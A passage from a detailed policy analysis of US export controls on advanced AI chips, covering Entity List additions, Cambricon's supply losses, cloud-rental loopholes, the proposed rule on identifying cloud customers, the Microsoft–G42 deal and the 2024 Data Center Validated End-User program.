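| PXW Semiconductor | 1 | Risk of diversion to a listed party | No |
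| Beijing UniStrong | 1 | Helping to export US electronics illegally to Iran for military drones and missiles | No |
| Tianjin Tiandi Weiye | 1 | Involvement in surveillance and repression in Xinjiang; enabling purchases for Iran's Revolutionary Guard | No |

The 21 AI chip organizations that BIS listed represent fewer than 21 separate businesses. Ten carry Cambricon's name, and seven more have names that tie them to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense electronics group, or to its 28th research institute. BIS had to list subsidiaries individually because the Entity List worked by name. BIS described all 21 as "major" AI chip organizations. That description fits Cambricon well but is harder to apply to the Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering, and BIS published no details that would show whether it fits.

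BIS listed YMTC, a large maker of memory chips, over the risk of diversion, not for building AI chips or supplying the military. BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) says the concerns in the diversion cases included the chance that the companies' products would end up with firms already on the list. US officials were also investigating whether YMTC had supplied Huawei without a license, Alper (2022) reported for Reuters in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*. Because YMTC's listing did not carry footnote 4, it blocked the company's American supplies but did not bring additional foreign-made goods under US law. Alper called the AI chip group's penalty "even tougher" because it also covered those goods.

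### What Cambricon lost

Cambricon designs AI chips and pays other companies to make them. It spun off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016, worked with Huawei on one of the first phone chips with AI functions, then lost Huawei as a partner, and listed in Shanghai in 2020. The academy's Institute of Computing Technology was in the same group of 21 as Cambricon.

Cambricon's prospectus that year showed how much it depended on foreign suppliers. According to Yicai Global, the company bought its wafers mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, and its design software and ready-made circuit designs mainly from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys and the British company Arm. American and Taiwanese companies received nearly 70 percent of its purchasing budget.

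The listing cut off Cambricon's access to design software and to manufacturing through different legal routes. Software from Cadence or Synopsys is American, so the ordinary license requirement covered it. Cambricon could presumably keep running the copies it had, but updates would require a license, and a chip designer needs them to keep up with each new manufacturing process.

Footnote 4 covered the wafers TSMC made for Cambricon in Taiwan because they met both tests. TSMC uses American machines, and Cambricon was the buyer. The October chip rule had already covered Chinese orders for chips that met the 3A090 thresholds, but Cambricon could still have had slower designs made in Taiwan. After December 16, it needed a license for any chip. Lin, in *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC*, expected TSMC to stop making Cambricon's chips on its already old 16-nanometer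 process, and wrote that Cambricon would find no manufacturer outside China for the more advanced 7-nanometer chip it had developed.

Cambricon's revenue then fell, and KrASIA's *Cambricon swings to profit as revenue multiplies 42-fold* describes the loss of TSMC as a heavy blow. But the company lost money in each of the seven years through 2023, by Fortune's (2025) count, and most of those years came before it was added to the Entity List.

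Cambricon has since recovered. Its revenue rose more than fivefold in 2025 to 6.5 billion yuan, and it made its first annual profit, as Zheng (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit*. Its customers include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. US limits on Nvidia's sales to China probably helped, since they left these companies looking for other suppliers.

The listing still mattered. Cambricon shipped only a little over 10,000 AI chips in 2024, according to Fortune, against 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei. TrendForce (2025) warned that Cambricon might not meet its plan to more than triple output in 2026 because capacity is short at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, where other Chinese designers compete for the same production lines. Cambricon has plenty of buyers but too little manufacturing capacity, a problem that a company still able to order from TSMC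 could get around.

### Whether the list moved from chips to facilities

Between 2015 and December 2022, the listings spread from the operators of supercomputers to the companies that build the machines and design their chips. Three of the four organizations that BIS listed in 2015 were computing centers, as were four of the seven in April 2021. None of the 36 listed in December 2022 has a name that identifies it as a supercomputing center or a data center. CETC Cloud comes closest, and the Institute of Computing Technology may well own large computers, but BIS listed both as part of the AI chip group. US rules for data centers followed within two years.

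The October 2022 rule can more plausibly be called a step toward controlling facilities. It tightened the restrictions on all seven national centers, and its end-use control applied to any supercomputer in China, no matter who owned it.

When BIS lists a computing center, it regulates the organization, not the building. Each entry gives an address, but the license requirement depends on who is a party to the sale. If the Wuxi center moved across town, it would still be listed, and if an unlisted company took over the old hall, the address would be at most a red flag. The entries set no limit on computing power and no rules about guards or tenants. A center therefore can't regain its supplies by improving security or turning away military users unless it persuades every agency on the committee to vote for its removal.

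The October 2022 list of 28 organizations and the December list of 36 also left out Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the operators that mattered most for commercial AI. These companies could still buy foreign chips below the 3A090 thresholds for their data centers, as long as no other control applied.

### Inspections and the cost of refusing them

The December announcement also reported the first results of a new policy on end-use checks, which is more relevant to later data-center rules than the 36 names are. In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign company before approving a license or after a shipment arrives. They confirm the company's identity and business and ask to see the goods. Alper reports that such visits in China require approval from the commerce ministry.

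For years a government could stall these visits with few consequences. BIS might put a company it could not check on the Unverified List, a milder measure than the Entity List. Exporters can still sell to a company on the Unverified List, but they cannot use license exceptions, and they must get a signed statement from the company before any sale that needs no license.

On October 7, 2022, BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a possible ground for adding a company to the Entity List. A memorandum from Matthew Axelrod, BIS's export enforcement head, set the timetable. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, if a government has not allowed an end-use check within 60 days of the request, BIS starts to move the company onto the Unverified List. If the check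 still has not happened 60 days after that listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. A company with a clean record could therefore be on the Entity List little more than four months after the request.

The company is penalized although its government is the one refusing inspections. BIS acknowledged this in the amended regulation, which states that an organization may pose a significant risk through circumstances "outside of its own control". The theory is that companies will press their government to let the inspectors in. Akin Gump pointed out a practical flaw in the policy. BIS had just put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List without indicating which were there because of their government, so a company might not know whether it faced a deadline.

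BIS moved YMTC, one of the 31, to the Entity List ten weeks later. It stated that it listed YMTC and SMEE for reasons unrelated to blocked checks, although the timing of YMTC's listing was consistent with the timetable.

China's commerce ministry became more cooperative. In early December, Alan Estevez, who led BIS, described a "change in attitude", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). On December 15, BIS removed 25 Chinese parties from its restricted lists after successful checks. The policy doesn't fully explain the cooperation, because BIS had removed nine other Chinese organizations on the day it announced the policy, so some checks must have happened earlier. Still, 25 removals in ten weeks suggest that the threat sped up the checks.

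Russia did not respond in the same way, and BIS moved nine Russian organizations to the Entity List because it still could not check them. The United States had already imposed sweeping export controls on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow had little American trade left to protect by admitting inspectors.

The same incentive matters for the on-site reviews that BIS later made part of its program for approved data centers. A government that hopes to receive more American chips has a reason to let officials in, but the threat of a listing is weaker if it already has all the chips it expects to get. Visits are also a limited check on use, because inspectors can count the servers and compare them with the shipping records but cannot learn from a count who will be renting the machines a month later.

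## Data centers outside China and rented computing power, 2023 to September 2024

In early 2023, a Chinese AI developer that could not import Nvidia's A100 could still have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips for a data center outside China, or rent time on chips that someone else owned. The October 2022 controls did little to restrict either option because they mostly applied to chips and supercomputers in China.

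BIS (2023) revised the controls in October 2023, citing public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. It was also worried about chips reaching China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. The revised rule took effect on November 17, 2023. It covered purchases in detail, but BIS only asked the public for ideas about rented computing power.

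### Chips designed around the old thresholds

Under the 2022 definition, a designer could keep a fast chip out of 3A090 by slowing its links to other chips. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. The A800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Without naming the A800, BIS wrote that some chips outside the controls were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models.

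BIS therefore dropped link speed from the definition. (BIS told one commenter that it had kept this measure, but the new thresholds don't include it.) Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now fell under 3A090, including the A800. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| Control-list entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
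| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density test is aimed at buyers who replace a few large chips with many small ones. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.04. If a designer cut it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but the density would still be 6.04 and all three would fall under 3A090.a. If the designer cut it into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248, below every TPP threshold in the table. The workaround is therefore still possible, but it takes more chips, and connecting them costs money and uses power.

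BIS was more lenient with weaker chips and consumer products. It exempted chips from 3A090 if they were neither designed nor marketed for data centers and had a TPP below 4,800. A new license exception covered more powerful consumer chips, such as those in the best gaming cards, and the data-center chips in 3A090.b. Exporters using the exception for shipments to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer, while shipments to the Gulf states needed no notice. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year from the exception and 200 license applications from the rule's wider license requirements.

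### Countries and parent companies

The October 2023 rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries, such as Israel, in favored groups. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, so their data centers now needed licenses for the most powerful chips. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China. Most buyers in the two countries could still expect a presumption of approval.

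A Chinese cloud company could avoid license requirements based on a list of countries by building data centers in a country that wasn't on the list. BIS therefore added the headquarters test, which required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world if the exporter knew they were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS said the test was needed because such companies could set up "cloud or data servers in other countries" and continue to train their models there.

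BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in the same way, so the headquarters test also applied to chips made in Taiwan. A chip factory may not know how fast a customer's design will be, so BIS gave factories a red flag they could check themselves. If a Chinese-headquartered customer orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor), the factory should assume it probably needs a license until it learns otherwise.

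The headquarters test is easier to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary than to a joint venture in which a Chinese company holds 40 percent, or to a start-up whose founders move its head office from Beijing to Singapore. BIS seems to have expected such difficulties, because it asked for comments on how to define a headquartered company and whether exporters could get the information they would need.

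A bigger limitation was that the test depended on who received the chips. Malaysia was in none of the three country groups, so a Malaysian-owned company could generally buy H100s without a license and rent all of them to developers in China.

### Supercomputers and BIS's questions about the cloud

The rule extended the supercomputer end-use control to Country Group D:5, which includes neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia. A center in Abu Dhabi could therefore exceed 100 double-precision petaflops without triggering the control, although it still needed licenses for advanced chips.

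BIS also asked whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly meet the definition of a supercomputer. They would, since about 1,500 H100s are enough to meet it. BIS wanted criteria that would exclude purely commercial machines but keep the control on those supporting foreign government agencies. Such criteria would have narrowed the control, which had so far applied regardless of a machine's purpose. They are also in tension with BIS's argument that military-civil fusion makes civilian users in China hard to identify.

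The commenter who had warned BIS about rented computing power thought that some of the machines might be in the United States, and that other governments, including those that coordinate export controls with Washington, might also give China access to theirs. BIS replied that it shared the concern. It asked cloud companies what rules they could follow and how they would recognize a customer developing a large model with dangerous capabilities. It suggested a rule might use thresholds for the number of parameters, the computing power used in training or the amount of training data.

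BIS also asked about a technical limit that would let chips work together in small groups but not in large ones. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with one another, but data could pass between the group and the outside world at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would identify one another with cryptographic signatures, and BIS might exempt such chips from the controls.

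The limit would severely slow training. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the updates that groups of chips exchange after each training step come to about 800 gigabytes. One exchange would take 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes, for a step that may otherwise last a few seconds. Developers could reduce this delay by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. The limit would still have had an advantage over the other proposals, because it would not require anyone to check who the tenant was.

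### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

BIS's difficulty with the cloud went back to an advisory opinion dated January 13, 2009. In a letter BIS received in October 2008, a company had asked how the EAR applied to businesses that let customers run programs on remote computers. BIS answered that providing computational capacity is a service and is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

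Even under the opinion, a cloud company is exporting if it sends the customer controlled software, or technical instructions that are not public. A separate rule forbids Americans from knowingly assisting certain weapons programs, even when they export nothing. A provider would therefore need a license if it knew its service would directly help a D:4 country develop missiles, or help anyone develop chemical or biological weapons.

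However, a provider had no duty to look for such customers. BIS said the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service was outside the EAR. The provider was also not the exporter of the customer's results, because the customer received the main benefit of sending them abroad.

The most far-reaching part of the opinion concerned a license exception for computers that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even remotely. BIS decided that this ban did not apply to a cloud service that drew on many machines at once, if nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. Otherwise, the ban would have affected machines that had never been exported under the exception. As a result, the ban could stop applying to an exported computer when its owner connected it to many others.

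BIS extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned applications that customers use on a provider's server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The finding held even when a foreign government used encryption software that it would otherwise have needed a license to receive.

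Both opinions are sensible readings of a law about shipping things, and they fit the services described to BIS at the time. In 2008 the company described loosely coupled computers in many places, running applications that the provider could not see. By contrast, a developer training a large model rents thousands of particular chips in one building, often for months under a negotiated contract. The provider still may not see the data or the code, but it knows the customer, the machines and the size of the job. BIS had warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, so it had some room to treat AI training differently.

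From 2023 to September 2024, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to their chips to users in places where shipping those chips would require a license, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap only in November 2026.

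Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wanted to use 10,000 H100s in early 2024. If it ordered them for Hangzhou, the license application would face a presumption of denial. If its subsidiary ordered them for Frankfurt, the headquarters test would apply. If it rented them from an unrelated company in Kuala Lumpur or Virginia, the rental itself would generally require no license, and the developer could train the same model.

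### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule for American cloud companies under a different body of law, the president's emergency economic powers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined instructions from two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch an attack and move on before investigators can identify them. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added a requirement to report when foreigners train certain large models.

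The rule would have applied to "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. Each American provider would need a written program for identifying its customers. According to the draft text in AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it.

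The provider had to verify this information before opening the account. It could choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. Its program had to specify when it would refuse or close an account because it could not form that belief. The provider also had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and make sure that its foreign resellers followed similar procedures.

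A provider would report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The report would identify the customer and the training run. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later but said it might include a training compute threshold.

Officials would have learned from a report that a Chinese developer was training a model in Virginia, but the report would not have stopped the training. The proposal let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or limit some accounts, but training a competitive language model would not have been grounds for doing so. The Secretary first had to find a pattern of malicious cyber activity by a foreign person or a significant number of such cases in a foreign country.

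The proposal also left out much of the overseas market. It applied to American providers and their resellers, so it did not cover a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips. BIS excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. The draft definitions did count an American company's foreign branch, which is legally part of the company, as American. Whether the rule covered a data center in Singapore could depend on whether its American owner ran it through a branch or a subsidiary.

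Inside the United States, by contrast, the proposal was very broad, covering free trials and services that deliver web pages or translate internet addresses, most of which have nothing to do with training AI. Many companies in this business are small. The i2Coalition, a trade group that includes cloud providers and web hosts, describes most of its members as small or medium-sized in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer identification costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 order.

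ITIF, a technology policy think tank, questioned the evidence for the rule in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It pointed out that nearly a decade after the United States declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, the public still knew little about the exact threat or how customer identity checks would help. The criticism is fair for checks aimed at hackers, who can use stolen identities and small accounts, but weaker for checks on large training runs. Customers who rent thousands of chips for months must negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill, so the provider can identify them at little extra cost.

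The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, records no later step, and AGORA, another tracker, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. By then, according to a March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo, President Trump had revoked the 2023 AI order, removing the legal basis for the training reports. The notice doesn't mention a revocation of the 2021 order, so the customer checks kept theirs.

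### License applications from the Gulf

The new license requirements affected the Gulf states most because those states were planning some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States and China. Restrictions there began before the October rule. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain licenses for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East.

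In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials had slowed decisions on large shipments of AI chips to the region while reviewing the security risks. Some applications had gone unanswered for weeks. The officials wanted time to work out a strategy for advanced chips abroad, including who would manage and protect the data centers.

A presumption of approval did not prevent such delays, because it affects what officials decide, not how quickly. The EAR nominally set a 90-day limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president, but several things pause that period. One is a request for assurances from the foreign government about how the items will be used, and Washington wanted such assurances from the Gulf.

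A commenter on the 2022 rule had asked for statistics on license applications that were still pending or had been returned without a decision. BIS answered that the law generally required it to keep licensing information confidential. The public record therefore doesn't show how many chips were waiting for licenses, or whether officials delayed Saudi applications for longer than Emirati ones.

### Microsoft and G42

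The best-known attempt to satisfy the U.S. government involved G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List. G42 denied the allegations about its Chinese connections.

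G42 was already changing suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not do much more with its Chinese partners if it wanted to deepen its relationship with American ones. G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, which they negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments but did not publish.

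Smith described some of the terms to Reuters the following month. G42 would remove Chinese equipment and check who its customers were, and Chinese companies would not be allowed to use the technology to train AI models. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

These terms went further than any general export rule of the time. BIS had only proposed customer checks, and only for American providers, while G42 accepted them by contract. The ban on Chinese training runs covered the rentals that the 2009 opinion had left outside the EAR. BIS could get this result without changing its definition of an export because G42 wanted chips that required a license.

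Enforcement was the weak point because the contract left it to Microsoft, which could take G42 to arbitration but had also invested $1.5 billion in the company. The U.S. government's own leverage came mainly from the licenses, since it could attach conditions to each one and refuse later ones.

The agreement did not authorize any chip exports. In December 2024, about eight months after the announcement, Axios reported that the US government had approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-run data center in the UAE. The license depended on how Microsoft ran the data center as well as where it was, because it required Microsoft to keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo and people connected to organizations on the Entity List.

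### Faster approval or more delay

Chip sellers and cloud companies had a commercial argument for faster approval. A customer who cannot get an American product in time may buy from another supplier, and in the Gulf the obvious alternative was Huawei. Data centers also tend to stay with the chips and software they start with. Commenters on the cloud proposal had similarly warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States.

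In 2024 this threat was probably weaker than the companies suggested. Chinese developers cut off from Nvidia's best products also wanted Huawei's AI chips, so Huawei probably had few to spare for giant data centers abroad. The companies' argument is stronger over a longer period, because buyers who expect a shortage of American chips have a reason to support a Chinese supplier early.

The Gulf governments wanted AI industries that would make their economies less dependent on oil, and they had the money and energy to build them. They could also point to G42, which had given up Chinese suppliers and investments to satisfy Washington. If a company did that and still waited indefinitely for chips, others would have less reason to do the same. Delays also made planning difficult, because a developer has to commit to buildings and power supplies long before the chips arrive.

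The security case for waiting was that a shipment is very hard to reverse. A chip may work for five years or more, and the government that promised to protect it could quickly change its policy in that time. Officials had to consider theft of the hardware, theft of the models stored on it and rentals to Chinese developers. Rentals required no smuggling, because an Emirati company could receive chips lawfully and then rent them to a developer in China unless the license or a contract prohibited it. Officials who approved a large shipment before settling those terms would have lost much of their leverage.

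This is a good reason to hold up a first shipment while officials write the conditions, but not to make every later applicant wait for the same negotiation. Few Gulf data-center companies could bring Microsoft's president onto their board, and as of September 2024 there was no published standard for guards, staff or tenants that they could meet to qualify for chips.

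## The Data Center Validated End-User program of October 2024

On September 30, 2024, BIS created a way for data-center operators to obtain standing approval to receive American exports. According to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), an operator would first satisfy the government's requirements, and American exporters could then ship to it under a general authorization instead of many separate licenses. BIS did this by expanding its Validated End-User (VEU) program, which until then had covered only companies in China and India. The experience of those companies gives some indication of how long such an approval lasts.

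### The older program and its removals

The original Validated End-User program dates from 2007, as Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) notes. BIS approves a company for particular items at particular addresses and publishes the details in the EAR. The earliest entries, from October 2007, include the American chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research, and a Boeing composites venture in Tianjin. Approved companies in China may use the items only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military purposes.

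Approvals varied widely in scope. Boeing's venture could receive certain machine tools only if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns. Samsung's plant in Xi'an could receive anything subject to the EAR that it needed to make flash memory, except extreme-ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuits. SK hynix, another South Korean memory maker, had a similar approval for its plant in Wuxi. BIS had revised both South Korean companies' entries in October 2023.

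The End-User Review Committee, which also runs the Entity List, decides who gets VEU status. It must vote unanimously to approve a validated end-user but can remove one by majority vote. It can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so the stricter outcome takes fewer votes on both lists.

In October 2024 the VEU list had ten companies in China and one in India. That December, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) removed three of the Chinese entries: the equipment maker AMEC and the chip manufacturers CSMC and Huahong Grace. The rule took effect three days before its publication. The Samsung and SK hynix plants and a Dalian plant listed under Intel's name lost their status at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. As of May 17, 2026, BIS's *Part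 748* lists only five of the original eleven companies.

BIS may revise, suspend or revoke a VEU authorization in whole or in part, and the regulation lists no grounds that it must establish first. A company can therefore keep all its commitments and still lose its status because U.S. policy toward its location has changed. Samsung and SK hynix went from almost unlimited approvals to none in a little over two years, a short time compared with the life of a chip plant or a data center.

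A company removed from the program needs licenses again for later shipments, but it keeps what it has already received. Removal becomes a serious problem for a chip plant almost immediately, because the plant continuously uses up spare parts and materials. A data center can run for years on the chips it has, with few replacements. The threat of removal is therefore weaker for data centers, unless the operator is still expanding or wants the next generation of chips.

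### Eligible places and equipment

BIS published the data-center rule in the Federal Register on October 2, 2024, and it took effect the same day. As an example of how it would have worked, suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates wants 20,000 H100s for two data halls, one in Abu Dhabi and one in Al Ain.

The data center had to be in a country outside group D:5 to which exports of advanced chips required a license. The UAE met both conditions.

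A company in Malaysia could not have used the program in 2024 and had no reason to, because the license requirement did not yet cover Malaysia. The program could improve security only where BIS already required a license, but some of the rentals that worried BIS were in places where it did not require one.

Read literally, the location test also admitted Macau, which needs a license for these chips but is not in D:5. BIS probably did not intend this, and any agency on the committee could have blocked an applicant from Macau. A Chinese company's data center in Dubai faced a different obstacle, because the rule prohibited using VEU items for any activity described in part 744 of the EAR, which then contained the headquarters test for advanced chips.

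The program covered items on the Commerce Control List that were necessary for a data center and needed a license for the destination, so network and encryption equipment could qualify along with AI chips. BIS excluded items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons and the "600 series" of military goods. The rule set no limit on the number of chips, but the committee could approve a shorter list of items than the applicant requested.

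The main benefit for the Emirati company would be that it, rather than its suppliers, held the approval. Under ordinary licensing, the seller of the servers and the seller of the network switches might each need a license, and a new supplier would have to apply for its own. Once the company had VEU status, all of them could ship the approved items to its two halls.

### What an applicant had to describe

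The company could apply itself, or an exporter could apply on its behalf. The US government could also propose a candidate, which was free to decline. Applicants sent the Commerce Department a request for an advisory opinion, in a package marked with the type of authorization they wanted.

The basic file was the same as for a factory in China. It covered the company's names and addresses, owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures, and relationships with governments and militaries. It also listed each item with its control-list entry, performance figures and intended use. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the program's rules, including on-site reviews by US officials.

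Data center applicants also had to describe the physical and "logical" security of each location, where logical security meant the controls on access through networks and accounts. BIS gave round-the-clock and third-party monitoring as examples. Applicants also had to describe their policies for employees' access to the halls and systems, their network layout, and their service providers.

An information security plan had to contain six parts:

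- a cybersecurity plan
- a plan for logging and monitoring activity
- a technology control plan stating how much computing power each end use required
- for a cloud provider, the standard configuration of its cloud and its process for managing tenants' identities and access
- a personnel security plan
- a plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents

In the preamble, the explanatory text that precedes a regulation, BIS wrote that the cybersecurity plan should include compliance with "relevant NIST standards", meaning those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The regulation itself does not mention NIST, and neither text identifies which standards are relevant. NIST's security catalogs range from around a hundred requirements for contractors with sensitive government information to more than a thousand controls and refinements for federal systems.

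The supply-chain requirement was much stricter in the regulation than in the preamble. The preamble referred to keeping out prohibited technology and vendors, while the regulation required a plan to keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data center and all Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. Taken literally, this would have covered even Chinese-made power cables and cooling fans, and few data centers could have complied. In January 2025, BIS narrowed the requirement to a plan to limit specified types of Chinese equipment.

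The applicant also had to disclose any business with organizations on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list of companies tied to foreign militaries. The preamble added several American sanctions lists to this disclosure. The applicant had to describe its export-control training and compliance procedures, explain why it needed each controlled item, and submit a list of current and potential customers. It could omit customers only because of a legal prohibition or similarly exceptional circumstances.

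The technology control plan went furthest beyond traditional export paperwork. Suppose the Emirati company assigns 12,000 of its chips to a state research institute training an Arabic-language model, 2,000 to an oil company processing seismic data, and 6,000 to smaller cloud customers. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, the site has 316 million TPP, of which the cloud business accounts for 95 million. Officials can ask whether the oil company needs 2,000 chips. They also have a baseline, so the company would have to explain the increase if its cloud business later used 14,000 chips.

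Officials learn more from the plan about capacity than about how it will be used. A cloud customer who rents 1,000 chips for "product research" may be training almost anything, and the operator may be unable to inspect the job. The operator can measure how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it relies largely on the customer's word about the purpose.

### Review by four departments and a foreign government

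The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed each application through the committee. They considered the applicant's compliance record, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its plans for future technology. They also assessed whether the applicant could prevent misuse of computing power and theft of hardware. They could require a site visit before deciding.

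The committee was supposed to decide within 30 calendar days. That period began only when all the agencies had received a complete application, and it paused whenever the committee was waiting for more information. If Energy found the Emirati company's logging plan too vague in the second week, for example, the period would pause until the company sent a better one. An agency that disagreed with the result could escalate the matter to a more senior interagency committee.

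The step involving the applicant's own government had no deadline. BIS wrote in the preamble that this government would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments with assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. BIS was less definite in its press release, where it said that some assurances must exist before any approval and that they "may" include ones from the host government. The regulation doesn't mention assurances, though it requires the committee to consider the country's export controls and its support for multilateral ones.

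An operator could therefore meet every requirement placed on it and still have to wait for governments to negotiate. This is defensible, since a company's promise to keep chips in the country means little if its government can seize or redirect them. But it leaves the company in a weak position, because its application may depend on disputes unrelated to its data center, and it takes no part in the negotiations.

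*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati officials accepted the security reasons for American chip controls but were frustrated with how the United States applied them and with the UAE's country classification. The Data Center VEU program did not change that classification, but it offered individual companies a way to avoid its consequences if their government took part.

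### What BIS could require in return

If all the agencies agreed, BIS would send a letter stating which items the operator could receive and on what conditions. It would also publish the operator's name and locations in the EAR, and shipments could begin only after that.

BIS intended to tailor each operator's conditions to the risks it saw, and it gave only examples of what those conditions might be. The descriptions in the application did not automatically become requirements for all applicants.

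| Subject | What the applicant had to describe | Example of a condition BIS could impose |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and networks | Physical and logical security at each location | Put specified physical and logical security measures in place |
| Staff and other people with access | Access policies and a personnel security plan | Bar people who work for organizations or countries of concern, or for anyone on the Entity List |
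| Customers and computing power | Current and potential customers; computing power needed for each use | Keep the computing power supplied to organizations or countries of concern below a ceiling |
| Inspections | Signed agreement to on-site reviews | Admit US officials as necessary to check compliance with the conditions |

BIS treated the information in a request as a continuing representation, so the applicant had to report any material change promptly, both during the review and after approval. If the Emirati company described armed guards in its request and later removed them, it had to tell BIS without waiting for its next scheduled report.

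The ceiling on computing power is the most significant example. Since its 2009 opinion, BIS had treated renting out computing power as a service outside the EAR. It could still limit rentals as a condition of VEU status, because the operator would accept the limit in exchange for chips. Microsoft had required G42 by contract to ban Chinese training runs. Under the VEU program, the US government would set the limit itself and could withdraw the authorization if the operator broke it.

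BIS published no number for the ceiling. Suppose the Emirati company's letter capped all customers headquartered in D:5 countries at a combined 8 million TPP, or about 500 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, 500 H100s perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is about 20 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, but a sixteenth of BIS's later threshold of 10^26. A cap of this size would allow ordinary commercial work but make a frontier training run at this site impractical.

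It would not stop a developer from renting 500 chips from each of several operators. Combining them for one training run would be awkward if the sites were far apart, but the developer could easily serve users by running a separate copy of a finished model at each site. The committee would also have to decide how to count a customer that rents 2,000 chips for one week a month.

Another weakness of the conditions was that they depended on the license requirement. If BIS stopped requiring a license for an item at the data center's location, or made the item eligible for a license exception, the conditions on that item no longer bound the operator. A later decision to relax controls on chip exports to the UAE could therefore have released the company from its promises about tenants, even for chips it already had. BIS could still review the old shipping records and penalize earlier violations.

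### Moving the chips and reporting on them

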